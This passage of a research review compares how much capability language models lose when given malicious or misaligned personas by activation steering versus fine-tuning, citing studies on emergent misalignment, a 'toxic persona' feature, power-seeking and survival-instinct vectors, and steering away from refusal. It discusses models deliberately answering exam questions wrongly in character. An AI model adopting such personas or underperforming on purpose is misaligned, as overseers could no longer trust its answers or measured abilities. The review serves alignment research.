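The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically supported in 14 of the 56 settings. The lack of statistical support in the other 42 is weak evidence that they had no loss. For example, if ten answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right, the score would fall by 9 points with a margin of error of about 11. The average across settings is more reliable than any single result, although every setting used the same 64 questions.

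One likely reason for the difference is the number of steered tokens, which may also explain Izawa and colleagues' stable MMLU scores. Raj's steering starts where the answer begins, so it covers only a token or two on MMLU but all the written working on GSM8K. Raj does not report how many GSM8K responses lacked a final number, so some of the GSM8K loss may come from unfinished answers.

The perplexity increase is harder to explain by a character's choices, because the model writes no answer and has nothing to refuse. It suggests some general disruption while the vector is active. Across all settings, η (the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream) had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the perplexity increase and 0.57 with the loss on GSM8K.

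The protected benchmarks can miss a model's failure to end its responses, because their answers are only one letter long. This happened when Llama 3.1 was steered away from refusal, using a coefficient that the rule had accepted at the 3-point limit. The steering had its intended effect: when a user asked how to avoid paying taxes, the unsteered model refused, while the steered one began with a refusal and then listed legal ways to reduce a tax bill. But 7 of the steered model's 24 open-ended responses were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Steering the same model towards hallucination caused this in 5 of 24.

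The shift in disposition did not always carry over to open-ended text either. Raj removed the prompts that led to endless responses, and a judge model then scored the remaining responses from 0 to 4 for three of the dispositions.

| Disposition | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

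Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but steering towards refusal did not increase refusal. Steering in either direction increased hallucination, possibly because disturbing the activations itself caused errors. Raj did not test survival instinct or corrigibility in open-ended text, so it is unclear how much of either trait remained when steering was kept within the limit.

### Random and shuffled vectors

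Any vector of this size might change a model's answers by disturbing it. Raj therefore compared each of the 109 interventions with 20 vectors of each of three kinds:

- **Random directions of equal length.** These show whether a push of the same size is enough to produce the effect.
- **Shuffled labels.** Raj swapped the two answers in each training pair with a probability of one half, recomputed the vector and rescaled it to the original length. The examples were the same, but they no longer consistently pointed towards the disposition.
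- **Random directions of equal output disturbance.** Raj adjusted the strength of random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about as much as the real vector did.

The real vectors shifted the disposition by an average of 0.124, compared with less than 0.004 for each kind of control. The averages understate the controls' effects, because random vectors push towards a disposition about as often as away from it, and these effects cancel out. A better measure is how often the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. This happened in about 96% of interventions when the controls were random directions of equal length, 84% when they were random directions of equal disturbance, and 72.5% when they were vectors made from shuffled labels. The last figure may be lower because random label swaps rarely balance exactly, so a shuffled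 vector can keep some of the disposition, which rescaling then magnifies.

The controls therefore show that the change in behaviour depends on the particular vector. Raj measured only the disposition under the controls, so it is unclear whether the loss of capability also depends on the vector. Running MMLU and GSM8K with the random vectors of equal length would have shown how much of the loss comes from adding any vector of that size.

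Other research suggests that side effects depend on the vector, but it mostly concerns how models respond rather than what they can do. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models and had a judge score the responses from 1 to 4 for 67 behaviours, such as concision and thoroughness. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007. Real vectors had statistically significant effects on a third to a half of the behaviours they did not target, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because the median leaves out the real vectors' negligible effects, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

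A single dimension, from elaborate to terse responses, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. Such changes in answer length could affect capability scores without any loss of knowledge. Ong and colleagues did not run capability tests, and they kept their steering coefficients below the point where text broke down.

### Why reports of the cost conflict

Raj's results seem to conflict with papers that report almost no loss from steering. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers steer at different strengths, use different tests and summarise their results differently.

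Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an early example of weak steering during the capability test in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. They trained steering vectors directly, so that adding a vector made responses with the trait more probable and subtracting it made them less probable. On Llama 2 7B Chat, vectors for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and willingness to accept a less ethical goal changed MMLU accuracy by at most half a point from its original 45.9%. They concluded that the vectors did not harm the model's knowledge.

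They ran MMLU only at coefficients of 1 and −1, but their clearest examples of a persona use 2. When they asked the model whether it would want to become President of the United States, a coefficient of 1 produced a careful answer about leadership skills and personal sacrifice. At 2, the model said it definitely would. The MMLU result therefore doesn't show how much capability the model loses at the coefficient where it clearly expressed a desire for power.

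Other studies have the same limitation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that Panickssery and colleagues also used coefficients of 1 and −1 when they found a loss of only a couple of points on MMLU. When Herbster and colleagues raised the coefficient for uniform steering on Llama-3.3-70B well beyond their chosen settings, the model's MMLU accuracy collapsed.

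A multiple-choice test can also miss capability loss from stronger steering. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models kept their capabilities across a range of steering strengths, but it tested them only on MMLU, scored from the probabilities of the answer options. A model that can no longer finish a paragraph could still get full marks on such a test if it ranks the right letter first.

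Averages and short summaries can hide large exceptions. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied how steering changes a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful help. To show that lost capability did not explain their results, they tested six models on MMLU with three vectors at coefficients of 1.5 and −1.5. They describe performance as "virtually unchanged", with maximum changes typically below 5%, but the scores in their table vary more than this suggests.

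| Model | MMLU unsteered | Range over six steered settings | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% | −1.5 |

MMLU fell by only 0.5 points on average across all 36 results, but that average includes losses of up to 8.5 points on Llama and gains of up to 12.3 points on Qwen2.5 7B.

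The gain is probably an artefact. Steering cannot add that much knowledge, and the unsteered Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.1% in Maiya and colleagues' experiment, so 46.1% seems too low to reflect its knowledge. Steering may have helped it answer in the expected form. Gemma's score of 22.0% is below chance and did not change in any setting, so it is weak evidence about whether steering affected Gemma's knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested factual recall with TriviaQA. Each of the four Qwen models scored exactly the same in all seven conditions, which would be surprising if the vectors had been active during the test.

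The losses on Llama look real. With the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers added the vector and by 7.5 when they subtracted it. The two interventions have the same length and opposite meanings, so this loss seems to come almost entirely from the disturbance to the model and hardly at all from the opinion. The other two vectors also lowered Llama's score in both directions, though less evenly. Under neuron steering, opposite traits also both lowered BBH scores.

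Capability loss can also vary greatly between traits under a single method. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) adjusted individual features of a model's activations to produce different styles of response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.1% on MMLU without steering and about 61% when steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive. When steered to be educational, it scored 24.7%, which is no better than guessing. An educational character would try to answer correctly, so the steering must have damaged the model's performance or its answer format. Adding a prompt to the steering raised the score to 50.9%, still far below the score with a prompt alone.

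### The comparison with prompting

A prompt is an alternative to a steering vector and may have fewer side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces SteerScope, a set of tests for comparing the two. The researchers used 19 activation steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning to try to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B express each of 500 concepts. A judge scored how clearly each concept appeared, from 0 to 2.

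SteerScope measures eleven side effects. Some are changes in capability, measured on benchmarks including MMLU, MATH (maths problems) and IFEval, and others are changes in fluency, bias, truthfulness and safety. SteerScope divides each change by the range of its scale and averages all eleven to get a composite side effect. A composite of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their range.

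Every steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method also had larger side effects. One of these was A-PSR, which learns a vector for every layer and varies the vectors' strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 on the composite measure.

The next table shows part of the trade-off on English prompts for 50 of the concepts. Relevance measures whether the response still addresses the user's request, and all three scores run from 0 to 2. DiffMean is the usual mean-difference vector, and the shuffled vector is computed from a random split of the same examples.

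| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | |
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Shuffled vector | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | |
| Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Shuffled vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

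DiffMean did worse than the prompt on every measure in both models. This matters for research on characters because persona vectors are also mean differences. The choice of layer may partly explain the result. The researchers steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller one, and Raj's search never selected a layer that late in any model.

The shuffled vector did almost no harm, but this is weak evidence that DiffMean's damage is specific to the concept. Two random halves of the same examples have nearly the same average, so their difference is short unless researchers rescale it, and the paper does not mention rescaling. An MMLU test on the smaller model provides better evidence. Some weak interventions raised accuracy slightly, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The two vectors have equal length, so direction as well as size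 affects capability at low strengths.

The overall result does not depend much on how the researchers weighted the side effects. They tried a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method had both a stronger effect and smaller weighted side effects than the prompt. With weights concentrated on a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Some steering methods also beat the prompt on individual capability tests, so steering can be the better choice for someone who cares only about a particular ability.

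The comparison may also be biased in favor of prompting. The researchers scored MMLU from the probabilities of the answer options, and a model told to mention a concept cannot do so when it only ranks four letters. The instruction can therefore have little effect on its answers, whereas a fixed vector changes its activations regardless. Prompting may lower MMLU scores only slightly partly because the model does not express the concept during the test.

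Concepts also differ from characters. The instructions for writing the prompts called for the concept even where it did not fit the question, so some loss of relevance was part of the task. Safety-trained models will usually mention a topic on request, but they may not adopt a malicious character, as Qwen's response to the misaligned constitution showed. A prompt that barely produces the character will have few side effects.

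## Comparing both routes on the same character at the same strength

A fair test would use steering and fine-tuning to produce the same character and compare capability at equal trait strength. When the stronger character also scores lower on capability, the extra loss may come from the extra strength. Unequal strength doesn't always invalidate a comparison, though. In Handa and colleagues' study, for example, it probably understated LoRA's lead over steering. Two studies used both methods on misaligned characters, but they measured the models' behaviour and did not compare the methods on a capability benchmark.

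### Features inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied what changes inside GPT-4o when fine-tuning makes it misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features and used 64 per token.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" fine-tuned all of GPT-4o's weights on insecure code or bad advice, then used 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment to compare each feature's average strength before and after training. Next, it steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, one at a time. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The one with the largest effect, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original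 GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

The researchers expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, much like η. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one that left at most 10% of responses incoherent. For most of their fine-tuning experiments, they set a stricter limit of 5%, or 15% if refusals and absurd answers also counted. They also did not match the two methods' misalignment scores.

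On a broader set of 179 prompts, steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, which no single feature reproduced. Two models with the same misalignment score may therefore be different characters, and only one of them may tend to answer exam questions wrongly. If steering with the toxic persona feature lowered an MMLU score, deliberate wrong answers would probably not be the cause.

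Subtracting the feature could also serve as a test for gated capability, if researchers checked whether a fine-tuned model's MMLU score recovered.

### A vector from a misaligned Qwen model

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how far unsafe behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured the share of unsafe responses on that subject and on others, such as cooking and DIY. The two rates approximately followed

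Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope b shows how readily the behaviour spreads.

Changing the learning rate, training time, weight decay or LoRA rank mostly moved models along the same line, but changing which layers were trained altered the slope. With medical training data and DIY questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If two such models both gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 10% of DIY questions, then at a medical rate of 84% the DIY rate would be about 26% for the model trained on its first three layers and 18% for the other.

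To get the steering vectors, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with a LoRA adapter. They ran ready-made bad and good answers to the same medical questions through this misaligned model and took the mean difference in activations at each layer. They then added these vectors to the original Qwen model, one layer at a time, with coefficients from 1 to 8.

Steering in the middle layers produced the most unsafe responses, and steering in early or late layers often produced few. The slope for this model fell almost steadily as fine-tuning moved to deeper layers but showed no consistent trend under steering, although the steering estimates were noisy at layers where unsafe responses were rare. A steered model and a fine-tuned one that are equally unsafe on medical questions could therefore differ on other subjects, so they might not match during an exam.

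The experiment shows little about damage to the model's capabilities. It excluded a setting only if at least a quarter of the responses were incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical, so a fairly damaged model could still pass. The appendix also lists a sampling temperature of 1.0 for the steering runs and 0.7 for the general evaluations. A higher temperature makes word choice more random, which can itself introduce errors.

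It also does not test whether a vector can reproduce a fine-tune. The vector is the difference between the misaligned model's activations on bad and good advice, so any change that training made to both cancels out. Reproducing the fine-tune would require the difference between the misaligned model's activations and the original model's on the same text.

### How much of a fine-tune a vector can copy

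Let δ(x) be that difference for an input x at one layer:

δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

Steering adds the same vector v for every input. If m is the average of δ(x) over a set of inputs, the average squared error of the copy is

average ‖δ(x) − v‖² = average ‖δ(x) − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

This follows from writing δ(x) − v as (δ(x) − m) + (m − v) and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because δ(x) − m averages to zero. Setting v = m removes the last term, so the best fixed vector is the average shift. The remaining term doesn't depend on v and measures how much the fine-tune's shift varies between inputs.

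Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, apply the same idea to a LoRA adapter with an adjustable scale s. For small s, the adapted activation is approximately

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the activation changes as the scale rises from zero. Their steering vector is the average of g(x) over many prompts. It has two sources of error. The approximation ignores effects that grow with s² or faster, so it gets worse at high scales, and averaging discards the variation in g(x). They prove that the averaging error is small if g(x) changes slowly with the input.

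The method was tested on three small models, with adapters for elaborate analogies, bullet points, or archaic, sophisticated language. The table shows how often responses had the requested style. The adapters acted on every layer, but the vectors acted on only one.

| Style | Adapters | Vectors derived from the adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 74.2% | 20.2% |
| Bullet points | 94.3% | 63.5% |
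| Sophisticated language | 66.1% | 44.2% |
| Average | 78.2% | 42.6% |

Ordinary mean-difference vectors averaged only 27.4%, so deriving the vector from an adapter helped. Some of the remaining gap must come from steering a single layer. The gap is largest for analogies, as we would expect from the derivation. An analogy has to suit the question, while bullet points look much the same on any subject. But analogies may also be harder to induce. The study compares styles and does not test what happens to knowledge or reasoning.

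The equivalence that Adila and colleagues derive mostly concerns steering with a flexible module, which computes its shift from the current activation, so the shift can differ between inputs. Averaged over six reasoning tasks, each model's score with this module came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of its score after full fine-tuning. With a single fixed vector in each layer instead, the average gap grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points. On ListOps, which requires working through long nested expressions, Qwen 3 4B scored 77.1% after full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the flexible module and 65.3% with fixed vectors. These scores are for tasks the models trained on, so they show how well steering can learn a task but don't measure its side effects. Adila and colleagues also warn that their equivalence may not hold when the changes are large.

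The derivation suggests that steering should do more harm than fine-tuning on questions where the character is irrelevant. Suppose that a fine-tune shifts activations by d on requests for advice and by nothing on exam questions. Researchers usually extract a persona vector from prompts that bring out the trait, which here would give v = d. The steered model then behaves like the fine-tuned one on advice, but its activations also shift by d on exam questions, where the fine-tuned model is unchanged. Averaging over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt would give v = d/2, which weakens the character on advice and still shifts activations on exam questions.

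Fine-tuning can do a different kind of harm by teaching an adapter particular wrong answers. The shifts that produce these answers differ from question to question, so they mostly disappear from the average. A fine-tuned model could therefore lose more than a steered one on subjects that its bad training examples cover. The derivation does not predict which method has the larger total loss.

It also has a practical limit, because a small error in the activations can change the answer a lot, and a large error can leave it almost unchanged. Later layers may also correct part of the mismatch. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering with the changes that a persona prompt causes in the activations. The prompt's effect varied greatly between tokens and was strongest at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could either become sycophantic or avoid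 it. A fixed vector has no such pattern at the layer where researchers add it, but a similar pattern began to appear several layers later, as the model partly restored the dependence on context that the vector lacked.

Researchers could test the prediction by taking a real misaligned fine-tune, computing m over a mixture of advice and exam questions, and adding m to the original model. If the fine-tune's drop in MMLU reappeared, a general shift would be enough to explain it. If the score stayed high, the drop would more likely depend on changes specific to each question.

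### Reading capability at equal trait strength

Heyman and Vandeputte's scoring method solves part of the matching problem. They steered three models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and used judge models to score trait strength and coherence. For each steering method, they searched for coefficients that put coherence just above and just below 80 out of 100, then interpolated to estimate the trait strength at exactly 80. This prevents a method from scoring higher by using a coefficient that strengthens the trait but makes the text incoherent.

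They also read each curve at the coherence of prompted responses, which sometimes changed the ranking. On Qwen2.5-7B at a coherence of 80, an ordinary persona vector scored 74.8 for trait strength, and a vector trained to make in-character responses more probable scored 69.5. At the coherence of prompted responses, the ordinary vector scored 34.8 and the trained one 51.8. Because the two curves cross, comparing them at a single coherence level can be misleading.

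The method compares trait strength at equal coherence, but measuring how much capability a model loses by taking on a character requires comparing capability at equal trait strength. Coherence cannot be used as a measure of capability, as Costa and Vicente's results with fine-tuned models show. Heyman and Vandeputte also compare steering only with prompting in their persona tests. But the same search and interpolation would work with GSM8K accuracy instead of coherence, and with both fine-tuned and steered models.

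For such a comparison, researchers would train an adapter and compute a steering vector from the same examples. They would run the steered model at several values of α and the fine-tuned model at several adapter scales s, recording trait strength and accuracy at each setting. Plotting accuracy against trait strength gives one curve per method, and the vertical gap between the curves at a given strength shows how much more accuracy one method loses than the other. The comparison is possible only at strengths that both methods reach. Very strong steering can weaken a trait, as it did with humour in Izawa and colleagues' example, so two settings may give the same trait strength. The one with the higher accuracy is then the fairer one to use.

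Researchers can vary a fine-tuned character by changing how the model is trained, as well as by changing adapter scale. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data, and GPT-4o became misaligned once the share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that several common training settings have similar effects on where an unsafe character appears, but they did not check whether those settings also reduce capability by the same amount.

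Measuring the trait on the benchmark questions is especially important here, because the two methods may spread the character differently across subjects. Researchers should also compare the distribution of trait scores, because two models with the same average can behave differently. An average of 60 could mean that every response is moderately malicious, or that 60% are extremely malicious and the rest are normal.

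### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes out answers to 1,000 four-option questions and gets 70% right. Researchers give it a malicious character, once by activation steering and once by fine-tuning, and want to compare the two methods at a trait strength of 60 out of 100.

| Method | Setting | Trait strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
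| Steering | α = 2 | 50 | 61% |
| | α = 3 | 70 | 55% |
| Fine-tuning | s = 0.8 | 55 | 66% |
| | s = 1 | 65 | 64% |

A trait strength of 60 lies halfway between the two settings for each method, so interpolation gives an accuracy of 58% for steering (a loss of 12 points) and 65% for fine-tuning (a loss of 5 points). The researchers confirm these figures by running the models at α = 2.5 and s = 0.9, then run further tests to split each loss into three parts.

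| Part of the loss | Test | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic damage | Loss under a random vector of equal length, or under an equally scaled adapter trained on good answers | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong answers given in character | Points recovered by an instruction to answer as an honest expert | 2 | 3 |
| Unreadable answers | Points recovered by an instruction to end with one letter | 4 | 1 |
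| **Total** | | **12** | **5** |

Half of the loss under steering would have occurred with any typical vector of the same length, and another third comes from the form of the answers. Steering has the larger total loss, but the character's own wrong answers account for 1 point more loss under fine-tuning. That difference could be chance, since each of the two estimates has a margin of error of at least about 1 point.

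Wrong answers given in character and unreadable answers both conceal knowledge the model still has. Adding them back to estimate what the malicious model could do if it tried gives 64% for steering and 69% for fine-tuning, which narrows the gap between the methods from 7 points to 5.

The split assumes that the parts add up:

total loss = generic damage + wrong answers in character + unreadable answers

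This is true if each lost question has a single cause and no cause changes the size of another. Some overlap is likely in practice. If the three causes struck the original model's correct answers independently, the steered model would keep

70 × (1 − 6/70) × (1 − 2/70) × (1 − 4/70) ≈ 58.6%

so the total loss would be 11.4 points instead of 12. An error of this size hardly matters, but it grows quickly with larger losses. Two causes that each spoil half of the correct answers would together spoil three-quarters of them, while simple addition would predict a loss of all of them.

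The causes can also affect each other. A model has to know the right answer to avoid it deliberately, so the character can mislead on fewer questions when the damage is severe. Damage might also make a talkative character ramble until it runs out of tokens, which makes its answer unreadable.

A random vector may also understate the damage from a real one, because damage can depend on a vector's direction as well as its length, as it did in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Damage specific to the real vector's direction would not appear in any row of the table, so the measured parts would add up to less than 12. Researchers should report the remainder as unexplained. If they instead calculated the character's share by subtracting the other two parts from the total, they would mistake this damage for deliberate wrong answers.

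Researchers can check for interactions by giving the steered model both instructions at once. In the example, the instruction to be honest recovers 2 points and the instruction to end with a letter recovers 4, so together they should recover 6 if the causes don't interact. If they recover 9, some questions needed both corrections, and the extra 3 points are due to the two causes jointly.
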